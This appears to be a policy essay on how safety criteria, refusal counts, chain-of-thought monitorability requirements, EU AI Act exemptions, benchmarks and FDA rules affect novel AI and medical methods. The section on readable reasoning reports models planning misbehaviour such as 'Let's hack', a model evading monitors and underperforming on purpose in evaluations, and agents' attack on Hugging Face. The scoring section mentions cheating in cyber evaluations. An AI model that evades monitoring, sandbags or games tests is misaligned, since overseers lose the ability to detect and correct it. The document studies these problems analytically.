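OpenAI changed the criterion along with the method, and the new criterion may favour safe completions. Its old policy on wrongdoing was based on whether the user was seeking instructions, while the new one is based on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. As a partial check, Yuan and colleagues had outside reviewers compare answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing the policy. For the two smaller versions, the reviewers rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87 per cent for refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other in 30 per cent. The reviewers were skilled at office work, though, and might not recognise a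 dangerous detail in an answer about biology.

In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion version gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe, which would fit their results on 620 biology prompts, where 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. An assessor who only counted passes and failures would ignore differences in severity, and so could reject a model whose mistakes were slightly more common but much less dangerous.

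On this evidence, which comes from the company that sells the models, rejecting safe completions because of a low refusal count would be a false rejection. The same count could also produce a false acceptance. If the test prompts were all openly malicious, o3 might score very well, and the assessor would not learn that it gives the full answer when the request is worded more politely.

Developers can also design a method to suit a count of refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a technique that makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests a model refuses. A model using it would probably keep its score on a refusal test. This may even be the better approach where a partial answer is already risky. But a standard that counted refusals would favour it over safe completions before anyone had compared what the two kinds of model tell people.

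### When a criterion requires readable reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers run automated monitors that read this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can work. A standard model passes information through a fixed number of layers, so a long enough sequence of reasoning steps has to go through the text at some point. Models have openly planned misbehaviour in this text, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

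A "looped" model feeds the output of some of its layers back into those same layers, so it can continue reasoning without writing anything. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes the intermediate results as lists of thousands of numbers that nobody knows how to read. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found looped models can match standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. A criterion that requires readable reasoning would put a fully looped model at a severe disadvantage.

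The question became practical in September 2026, after The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that, if the report was true, the company seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring. He and his colleagues said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper, which asks developers to report this kind of change.

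The case for rejecting such designs is that overseers rely heavily on the text. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct their attack on Hugging Face in July. Several other experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might take the design further until nobody could follow any of the reasoning. Winter (2026) states more generally in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI.

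OpenAI's own tests gave critics some support. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

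Yet Astra also behaved better than its predecessor, drawing roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. An assessor would therefore prefer Astra on behaviour but the older model on readability. The two results are hard to weigh separately, because good behaviour in a test is less reassuring when the model is better at hiding what it is doing. However, OpenAI found the evasion mostly by asking for it, so the tests show that Astra can evade but provide much less evidence about whether it would do so unprompted.

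The opposing argument is that readable text is only a means of oversight. Korbak and colleagues admit that a chain of thought can look harmless while the harmful reasoning happens elsewhere in the model. They also warn that an unconditional commitment to preserving readable chains of thought could shut out better safety methods, such as training that corrects the reasoning directly. They advise developers to consider whether to go ahead with a design that lacks readable reasoning, and to document the decision if they release the model. The European Commission's chapter is similarly flexible. It lists less legible reasoning and significant new architectures as examples of what a company should report to officials, but forbids neither.

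Readability may decline even without looping. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reported that models that predict text better, or have certain changes to their architecture, are also better at reasoning without a chain of thought. They also found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. They expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. If they are right, a ban on looped designs would give up the savings and only delay the problem. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a delay could still be valuable if researchers used it to find a replacement.

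The evidence has also changed quickly. In March, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described a study in which one common type of reinforcement learning cut models' control over their reasoning by more than a factor of ten. GPT-5.4 Thinking steered its chain of thought as instructed only 0.3 per cent of the time when the text ran to 10,000 characters. The March and November findings may be compatible, since the training methods and tests can differ. But a standards committee that relied on the March results would have had reason to review its work by the autumn.

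A more durable criterion could require overseers to catch specified kinds of misbehaviour at a stated rate, by any means. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate the first one's internal reasoning into text. It also calls for tests of what a model can do without a chain of thought, since a model that can do nothing dangerous without one needs less monitoring. Until someone shows that such a translator is reliable, it seems right to reject a highly capable model that reasons entirely without text. The case for rejecting Astra is less clear, because it still writes out much of its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, and said that it would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

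### What a missing test costs

A rejection can be correct even if the method later turns out to be sound, because the assessor has to decide on what is known at the time. Suppose a new method has a 0.6 chance of being sound. Accepting a sound method brings a gain of 10, accepting an unsafe one brings a loss of 100, and rejecting either brings 0. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Accepting the method untested is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34 on average. The assessor should therefore reject it, although it is more likely to be sound than not. With these stakes, accepting it untested would be worthwhile only if the chance of soundness were above about 91 per cent.

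Now suppose a test becomes available at a cost of 2, and the assessor accepts every method that passes it. The outcome depends on how many unsafe methods pass.

| Decision | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept untested | 6 − 40 | −34 |
| Reject untested | 0 | 0 |
| Use a perfect test | 6 − 2 | 4 |
| Use a test that passes 90% of sound and 5% of unsafe methods | 5.4 − 2 − 2 | 1.4 |
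| Use a test that passes 90% of sound and 10% of unsafe methods | 5.4 − 4 − 2 | −0.6 |

Without any test, the assessor is right to reject, but forgoes the 4 that a perfect test would have made possible, or the 1.4 from a good imperfect one. Critics of a rejection can therefore be right that somebody should have built a test, even though the decision itself was correct.

The lax test in the last row of the table, which passes 10 per cent of unsafe methods, is worse than having no test route. It would be worth 1.4 if it were free, but it passes too many unsafe methods to cover its cost. If it passed more than 13.5 per cent of them, it would do more harm than good even if it were free. Much depends on the stakes. With a loss of 20 instead of 100, the same test is worth 2.6.

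It also matters who pays for the test. If the developer pays the full cost but receives only 3 of the 10 that a sound method is worth, even a perfect test has an expected return for the developer of 0.6 × 3 − 2 = −0.2. The developer will probably not run the test, although it would be worth 4 to everyone combined.

### How far the law exempts research

The EU AI Act leaves much research alone through two broad exemptions. Under Article 2(6), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act does not apply to AI systems or models, or their output, if their makers developed them and put them into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. The reason, according to *Recital 25*, is that the Act should support innovation and respect the freedom of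 science.

These exemptions cover a lot of work. A team at the hospital could train an experimental scan reader and try it on stored images without meeting the Act's requirements. A chemist who builds a model purely to study reactions may never have to meet them. A university group could also study looped models for years under the exemptions.

The Article 2(8) exemption ends when a product reaches the market or goes into service, and it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the EU AI Act regulates separately. If the hospital team tried its scan reader on patients during ordinary care, it could no longer rely on the exemption. Article 2(6) exempts only systems whose sole purpose is research, so a general chatbot does not qualify just because a chemist uses it for research. According to the Act's recital, any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act.

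AI companies also use unreleased models internally, often to help build the next ones. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that Article 2(6) exempts only models trained and used solely for scientific research, not all internal use. On that reading, the Act would cover a model that also wrote code for the company's products. Companies that sign the EU code accept duties that begin even earlier, since under the European Commission's chapter they must assess risks throughout development, including before release.

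The exemptions protect the experiment, but the criteria still apply to whatever it produces. A company that expects its new method to fail the eventual test has less reason to pay for the research, even if the research is legal. The exemptions also do not bind peer reviewers. Article 2(6) does not help a biologist whose chatbot refuses a question about viruses, because it gives researchers no right to a less restricted model.

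### Letting vetted researchers through

Some developers now respond to blunt safeguards by offering vetted access, which means they check who is asking and relax the restrictions for people they trust. The European Commission's chapter lists this among its examples of safety measures. In the decision example, vetting raises the chance that a request is legitimate. If it raised that chance from 60 to 95 per cent, with the same invented stakes, the expected value of answering would rise from −34 to 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

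OpenAI runs several such programmes for biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. The programme offers a less restricted service to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, after considering factors such as their biosafety and security controls. A separate tier, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use the company's main models for biological work after they supply information about themselves and their plans.

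OpenAI gives access to GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life-sciences model, only to users it has vetted. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that the model would go to select enterprise customers doing legitimate research with strong security and governance controls. OpenAI's *Request access* page calls this a limited release and tells applicants who cannot get in now that they may be eligible later. In May, OpenAI added a programme for defence against biological threats. Buntz's *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (2026) reports that the programme sponsors access for vetted outside developers who build tools for pandemic preparedness and biosecurity, and offers early access to federal agencies.

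The entry conditions suggest that these programmes have limited reach. They mostly serve organisations, and several require contracts or governance of a kind that large companies already have. A small university laboratory may do equally legitimate work but lack the paperwork, and an independent researcher has no obvious way to get access. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many researchers have access or how many it has turned down, so it is hard to tell how much the programmes reduce the obstacles researchers face.

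Security researchers have a similar problem, because a defender's request to break into a system reads much like an attacker's. Yuan and colleagues cite "exploit this buffer overflow" (a common type of software flaw) as a request whose intent is hard to judge, and note that their automated classifier tended to label such requests malicious. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. That seems a sensible precaution against attackers, but a researcher who routinely probes software for weaknesses could plausibly be flagged too.

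Researchers who study the security of AI models have a firmer claim to access under the EU code. The European Commission's chapter requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version, its chain of thought if it has one, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies must publish the criteria they use to assess applications. They may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. But companies do not have to provide this access for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an older one. The requirement also does not cover people who want to use the model to find flaws in other software.

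## Do shared benchmarks push novel AI research aside?

The EU AI Act's exemptions let a university group study an unusual method, but the group still needs money and somewhere to publish. Reviewers at the big machine-learning conferences often want to know how a method scores on a benchmark that other researchers already use. A method that scores poorly may lose support years before a safety assessor would see it.

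*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of a research benchmark: a problem that defines what a model should predict, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a well-known early example, models have to recognise handwritten digits and are scored on accuracy. Benchmarking spread from the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, made it the norm for the AI research it funded.

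### The case against a single yardstick

In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that the field now relies too heavily on benchmarks. They accept that shared tests made progress fast and easy to compare, and they don't want to abolish the tests, but they worry about work whose value nobody can see yet.

Lotfi and colleagues borrow the word "exaptation" from biology, where it refers to a trait that evolved for one function and later became important for another. Some bones in the jaws of early mammals, for example, became part of the middle ear. Similarly, engineers built graphics processors to draw graphics quickly, and the processors later made it practical to train large neural networks. An idea can be reused like this only if somebody preserves it in the meantime. They call the loss of such ideas an "exaptation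 tax".

They start from the claim that benchmarks affect which work survives. Good scores help researchers publish, and publications help them get funding and jobs. Rejection can end a line of research. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, cite a 1990 estimate that applicants abandon a third to a half of the projects that funders reject. That figure covers every reason for rejection, though, and some of those projects presumably deserved to end.

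Lotfi and colleagues then argue that the comparison is unequal because an established method comes with years of tuned settings, training recipes and software, and the developers of a new one must rebuild much of this before they can compete. Suppose an established method scores 80, with 10 of those points coming from tuning, while a new method scores 74 without tuning and would reach 84 with the same amount of it. A reviewer who compares 74 with 80 would reject the better method, and its developers might never get the money to tune it.

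Lotfi and colleagues contrast tasks whose criteria for success don't depend on who evaluates the model, such as recognizing a bird in a photograph or playing Go, with the goals of making AI aligned (roughly, in keeping with human values), interpretable and safe. People have to work out together what these goals require, and they still disagree. Decades of experience suggest that better scores on capability benchmarks go with real progress, but nobody has shown the same for safety benchmarks. If researchers settle on the wrong safety measure early, they may drop the work that would have led to a better one.

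Fairness is one of their examples, and the hospital's scan reader from earlier shows the difficulty. Suppose it reads scans from 100 older patients, of whom 50 are ill, and 100 younger ones, of whom 20 are ill. In both groups, it flags 80 per cent of the ill patients, and 80 per cent of the patients it flags are ill. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 healthy older patients (20 per cent) and only 4 of the 80 healthy younger ones (5 per cent). With these rates of illness, software that catches any ill patients can make all three figures equal only if it never flags a healthy one. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most, however many scans are available.

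The contrast between capability and safety is less sharp than Lotfi and colleagues suggest. A safety test can have a definite answer, such as whether an agent completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, while judging a capability such as summarizing is partly a matter of taste. The contrast applies best to safety criteria such as fairness or the right level of caution in an answer. Dangerous capabilities can be measured fairly objectively, and people mostly have to decide how much capability is too much.

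### What the historical examples support

Reviewers have accepted at least one new idea in AI that had no winning score. In 2014, a group of researchers introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The researchers did not claim that their images were better than those from existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough for the conference, now called NeurIPS. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

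Researchers had tried neural machine translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until around 2014. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that benchmarks and the software built around the older methods slowed the change, though they acknowledge that benchmarks eventually confirmed that the neural approach was better. Limited hardware and data may have caused much of the delay. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, note that many key ideas behind deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, date from the 1950s and 1980s but needed the hardware and data of the 2010s. If a neural translator really was worse on the computers of 1997, its low score was correct at the time, but giving up on the idea would still have been a mistake.

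Backpropagation, the method researchers use to train neural networks, fits the argument less well. Its mathematical core appeared in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, but it became popular in AI only in 1986. Lotfi and colleagues date the start of the benchmark period to 1987, so benchmarks cannot explain the 16-year delay. This history does support their more modest claim that the field could not have known in advance what it needed.

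Benchmarks have also helped an unpopular method. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes AlexNet as the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning. This neural network achieved a breakthrough error rate on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark in 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a lot of stigma. He thinks a striking result on a test everyone understood changed people's minds, which might otherwise have taken many more years.

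ImageNet helped deep learning because deep learning was good at what ImageNet measured. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and Peterson trace the field's concentration on deep learning back to benchmarking. According to a partial summary of their account in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), several established approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly around 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame narrow tests, which suited deep learning because its scores rise reliably with scale. Methods with other advantages, such as being easier to explain, got little credit for them. Benchmarks could also undervalue a safety technique that makes a model easier to inspect but leaves its accuracy unchanged.

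All these stories are about ideas that eventually succeeded, so they can show delay but not permanent loss. Suppose ten good ideas survived a period of neglect. If another 50 were abandoned in the same period, benchmarks may have done great harm, and if none were, they did little. The published history would look much the same in both cases, because hardly anyone writes about an abandoned idea that might have worked. Measuring the loss would require knowing what would have happened to the same ideas under different rules.

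### Five objections

One of the five objections that Lotfi and colleagues answer is that the benchmark system works. The benchmark era produced GPT-4 and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* says benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Lotfi and colleagues reply that benchmarks selected successful ideas from those that earlier researchers had kept working on when they were unfashionable, and that success with capabilities is weak evidence about safety. The point about safety is fair, but the historical one is less convincing because some of that persistence happened during the benchmark era. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun continued to work on neural networks through the 1990s and 2000s, while most of the field preferred support vector machines, so the system left some room for dissent.

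Critics can also say that nobody could disprove a claim about innovations that never happened. Lotfi and colleagues admit that they cannot identify the lost ideas. They compare the situation to conservation, where people protect many species because they don't know which will prove essential. The comparison is helpful but overstates the loss, because a published idea, unlike an extinct species, can be revived, as backpropagation was. The practical knowledge and careers of the people who worked on an abandoned idea are still lost, so the exaptation tax is plausible, but its size is unknown.

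Another worry is that protected venues would shelter bad research. Lotfi and colleagues agree that nobody can reliably tell a neglected discovery from work that deserves neglect. They would still require a project to excel by some criterion, such as rigour or conceptual clarity, and would protect it only for a limited time before reviewing its results. This is reasonable, but the right length of time is hard to choose. The long short-term memory network, a design from 1997 that later powered voice assistants, drew few citations for about a decade, so it would have looked like a failure after five years of protection.

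Some people think the leading AI companies already solve the problem, since they have the resources to ignore leaderboards and explore. Lotfi and colleagues answer that a few companies would then choose the questions, and that companies may neglect safety research because a company pays the full cost of a discovery while much of the benefit goes to others, including competitors who can use it for free. That seems right, though it supports public funding as much as it supports changing how reviewers judge papers.

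For safety standards, the most important objection is that safety needs more measurement, and that a looser approach would give up rigour where it matters most. Lotfi and colleagues say they want better metrics too, but object to letting a metric decide which research survives before anyone has shown that it tracks the real goal. This is their best reply, and it fits the evidence that refusal rates can mislead. A funder can follow this advice by backing several approaches and seeing which works, but an assessor with a product to approve must use some criterion now.

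They conclude that the risks are lopsided, because the field wastes some effort if they are wrong but may be discarding what it most needs if they are right. This is a good argument for deciding what research to fund, but it doesn't carry over to decisions about releasing a system, where a mistaken exception could get people hurt. They also warn that benchmark habits are entering AI regulation, and that assumptions in legal standards are "an order of magnitude" harder to revise than research norms. They offer no measurement for that figure, although legal standards are surely harder to revise.

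### Do reviewers penalise novelty?

Several studies have tried to measure how scientists treat novel work. None tests the effect of AI benchmarks, but they can show whether people who judge research tend to mark down unfamiliar ideas.

In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan analysed 661,643 papers published in 2001. They treated a paper as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. New pairs from distant fields counted for more. About 89 per cent of papers had no new pairs. The researchers called the top 1 per cent in each field "highly novel".

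One of their examples is a 2004 paper that described a way to image brain tissue by repeatedly scanning a block and shaving off a thin slice. It cited 19 journals, which make 171 possible pairs, and nine of those pairs were new, enough to put the paper among the most novel 1 per cent in its field. It took until 2012 to reach the most cited 1 per cent of biology papers.

Highly novel papers in general followed a similar path. In the first two years, their odds of being among the most cited 1 per cent were about a quarter lower than those of comparable papers with no new pairs. After 15 years, their odds were 57 per cent higher, which would raise a 1 per cent chance to only about 1.6 per cent. Their odds of ending up among the least cited tenth were also 15 per cent higher. Their eventual success came mainly from citations in other fields, and they appeared in journals whose impact factor (a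 measure of recent citations per article) was about 17 per cent lower than expected.

Wang and colleagues conclude that citation counts over two or three years are biased against novel research. Their study includes only published papers, so it can't be used to estimate how many novel ones were never published. It also measures novelty by whether a paper cites a new pair of journals, which doesn't establish that the paper's idea is good. Citations also measure influence, and a widely cited method can be unsafe.

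Boudreau and colleagues studied an earlier stage, when a project is only a proposal. They worked with a US medical school offering grants for research on endocrine-related disease. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 randomly chosen proposals out of 150, without knowing who had written them. A little novelty helped, but the most novel proposals got lower scores. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), an earlier version of the study, estimated that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150.

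The researchers randomly assigned evaluators to proposals but could not randomise how novel the proposals were. They tried to control for quality and found that doubts about feasibility explained only a minority of the penalty for novelty, but they could not rule out that very novel proposals have worse prospects on average. Their other main result was that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, by up to 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, probably because they noticed more of the flaws. This result is more reliable because it comes directly from the random assignment.

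Journals seem more receptive to novelty. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) obtained the review files for 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including rejected ones. They measured novelty by unusual pairs of journals in the references. The average acceptance rate was 32 per cent, and the rate for the most novel fifth of manuscripts was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. But being conventional in other respects helped even more, as manuscripts whose references mostly followed familiar patterns had a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional ones.

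Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a theory that may explain why grant evaluators mark down novelty while journal editors reward it. An author submitting a paper can persuade sceptics with results, but a grant applicant has only a plan. If this is right, benchmarks may hurt a novel method when it is immature and help it once it works, as ImageNet helped deep learning. It would also explain why people who study the same system can honestly disagree about whether it is hostile to new ideas.

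For safety standards, the evidence is indirect. An assessor who reads an argument for a new safeguard with little track record is more like a grant evaluator than a journal editor, and may well be too hard on the most unfamiliar methods. However, the medical grant evaluators were deciding which ideas to fund, and an assessor who protects the public has better reasons to be sceptical of an untried method.

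### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger and colleagues studied AI research directly by picking out the AI papers from 1.84 million posted on a large preprint site up to August 2020. A computer program sorted the words in the abstracts into topics, of which 557 were specific enough to use. The researchers then measured diversity by how evenly the papers were spread across topics, by how different the topics were from each other, and by a combination of the two.

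On the evenness and combined measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Sorting the papers in different ways gave broadly the same pattern, though some versions showed a decline at the end. Lotfi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AI research has focused on narrower themes in recent years. That claim is too strong. Diversity grew during the first years of the deep learning boom, even though benchmarks were dominant then. The data also end in 2020, before chatbots became popular.

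In random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, papers with company authors were less diverse than the rest on every measure. Companies concentrated on areas such as language, computer vision and hardware for deep learning, and did less work on health applications and ethics. They did relatively more than universities on some kinds of safety research, such as adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an input to fool a model.

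The evidence was less clear when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organisations and allowed for how much each published. Only five of their 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other organisations were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The paper's table has stars next to all 18, but most of the test statistics are too small to justify them. Some leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, had some of the narrowest research, as did Google and Microsoft, so it is hard to blame companies alone.

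Other sciences may be narrowing as they adopt AI. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper in which Hao and colleagues analyzed 41 million papers and found that AI tools increase individual scientists' output but narrow the range of themes that scientists study collectively. One possible reason is that AI works best where data is plentiful, so scientists who use it end up working in the same areas. Or scientists in crowded, data-rich areas may have adopted the tools sooner.

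*From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that the use of deep learning has grown faster than scientific output as a whole since 2015, while the use of linear and logistic regression has stagnated or fallen behind. Scientists often use regression to estimate how one thing relates to another, and deep learning mainly to predict. If journals come to expect high predictive accuracy, studies that aim to explain may be harder to publish.

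None of these studies isolates the effect of benchmarks. Computing costs, commercial interests and the success of deep learning could each produce the same pattern. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that benchmarks plausibly make the narrowing worse, because a shared score most rewards those who already have the most computing power and the best software.

### When AI systems do the research

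An AI system that does research needs a way to tell whether its experiments have succeeded, and an automatic score is the easiest. Lotfi and colleagues quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, who compares machine learning to a huge search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible". Automated researchers could make these step-by-step improvements far faster than people do, and have even less reason to pursue other goals.

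Faster experimentation also makes a fixed score less reliable. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) points out that random variation between training runs can be larger than the improvements researchers report. Suppose an AI system tries 1,000 variations on a method and none of them is really better. If chance typically moves each score by about one point (one standard deviation), the best of the 1,000 will look about 3.2 points better than it is. A human team with time for only ten variations would overestimate its best one by about 1.5 points.

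| Variations tried | Average false gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |

The researchers could remove this error by testing the winner again on fresh questions, where its false gain would vanish on average. A second test does not help if the score measures the wrong thing, as a refusal rate does when used alone. AISI found cheating in its cyber evaluations, which suggests that some systems would also look for ways around the scoring.

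AI agents might resolve one of the main complaints against benchmarks, that a new method needs years of engineering before it can compete. If agents could do that engineering in a week, the developers of the hypothetical method above could show a reviewer 84 points instead of 74. Faster engineering might then help unusual ideas more than any reform of peer review.

Early evidence suggests that AI agents are better at engineering than at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases studied. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else tackles their question. Even so, an automatic check that the code ran and produced a result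 could have passed work that experts rejected.

### Reforms to reviewing and funding

Lotfi and colleagues want conferences to run several scoring systems side by side and accept the best papers from each. Suppose a conference has room for two of three papers. Paper A gets 9 out of 10 for its benchmark results and 5 for novelty, paper B gets 8 and 6, and paper C gets 3 and 10. If the conference averages the scores, A and B get in with 7 each, and C misses out with 6.5. If it instead reserves one place for the best benchmark result and one for the most novel idea, A and C get in, and B is left out even though it is good in both respects. Whether this is a better outcome depends on how many papers like C turn out to matter.

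Some venues already depart from the usual approach. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* judges papers on correctness and significance, and doesn't require a benchmark gain. ICML, the conference that published the argument by Lotfi and colleagues, has a position paper track where researchers can criticise the field's methods without presenting a new one. Lotfi and colleagues would also treat disagreement between reviewers as a possible sign of an interesting idea. Disagreement can equally mean that a paper is confusing, so an editor would still have to read it.

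Studies of novelty suggest some easier changes. Wang and colleagues advise evaluators to count citations over more than two or three years and to include reviewers from other fields, where novel papers find most of their readers. Boudreau and colleagues found that hiding applicants' names did not remove the penalty for novelty, and they doubt that adding more evaluators would, because a bias that everyone shares does not average out. But the choice of evaluators matters a great deal. When they simulated ranking the proposals using only the evaluators closest to each topic, the average proposal moved by more than 30 places out of 150.

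Partial lotteries are another way to deal with such uncertainty. Reviewers first remove proposals below a basic standard of quality, and the funder then draws at random among those that are too close to call. Suppose 40 proposals are left for ten grants, and half of them are unusual. Reviewers who prefer familiar work might choose ten conventional proposals, while a lottery would fund five unusual ones on average. But if reviewers can tell which of the 40 are best, a lottery would waste that knowledge. It also doesn't help proposals so novel that they fail the first stage, and Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers penalized the most novel proposals.

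Some research funders already use versions of this scheme, but Lotfi and colleagues cite no trial in which a lottery, a parallel track or temporary protection led to better research. They rely mainly on theory, such as a model of scientific communities in which researchers who share everything agree sooner, but those with fewer connections are more likely to reach the right answer.

Funding lotteries could help fill this gap by providing the comparison that the historical examples lack. If a funder drew 50 winners from 200 proposals of similar quality and followed all 200 for ten years, the losing proposals would show what happens to comparable ideas without the grant. Some would find money elsewhere, and others would be abandoned. The difference in results between the two groups would give a first estimate of how much research is lost when a funder rejects a proposal.

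## What have medicine, toxicology and aviation found?

No one has compared how new AI methods fare under different safety rules over decades, because the field is too young. Economists can get closer to such a comparison with medical devices, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated since 1976. Its records include the dates when companies applied for approval and received it, so economists can compare the companies that went first with those that followed.

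### The first device of its kind

Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to enter a new medical device market spent 34 per cent longer in the approval process than later entrants, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies roughly 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for the followers. Stern used 30 years of FDA data on devices such as coronary stents and silicone breast implants, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. Earlier studies of drugs had found that early entrants were approved faster.

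Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, which suggests that delays weren't simply due to reviewers needing time to understand it. One of her examples is the implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA first approved these in the 1980s, and from 1998 it gave some modified versions a new product code. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that the modified versions faced a delay even though the agency had years of experience with defibrillators.

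The main difficulty seems to have been deciding what evidence to ask for. The FDA was unsure how to assess results from different kinds of trials, and companies were unsure which data to collect. Devices also vary more than drugs do, so general testing rules are hard to write. When the FDA published guidance on nine types of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months. FDAnews gives reductions ranging from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 months for drug-coated stents. The FDA chooses when to publish, probably after reviewers have seen several applications, so growing experience may explain part of the drop, though the defibrillator case suggests that experience alone was not enough.

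A lack of fixed standards can also hold back new methods. Many of Stern's pioneers had no guidance written for their type of device, and they waited longer as a result. A developer facing the hospital's exact-match test at least knows the requirements and can argue against them, while a company with no published criterion may pay for a clinical trial and then learn that the reviewers wanted different data.

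Stern's results don't show that rigid guidance is harmless, though. The faster approvals went to later devices of the same type, and most of them presumably resembled the ones the FDA had in mind when it wrote the guidance. A device that worked on a different principle might have gained nothing. Approval times also exist only for devices the FDA approved, so they leave out any ideas that companies gave up.

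The pioneer effectively pays to teach the regulator what to ask for, and its competitors get the resulting guidance for free. Stern estimates the cost of the delay at more than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small companies are less able to bear this cost. According to FDAnews, they made up 6.9 to 17.2 per cent of pioneers in devices, compared with 36.4 to 54.5 per cent in drugs. In the interview study *Stuck in translation*, developers of digital health products named both a lack of relevant regulation and the complexity of existing regulation as major obstacles.

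### When the FDA relaxed its rules

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, at an average cost of $75 million. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, at an average cost of $24 million. Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their facilities. The cost figures come from a survey of mostly young companies, which had some reason to overstate them. The agency sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class, and *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) used these moves to estimate the effects of the stricter rules.

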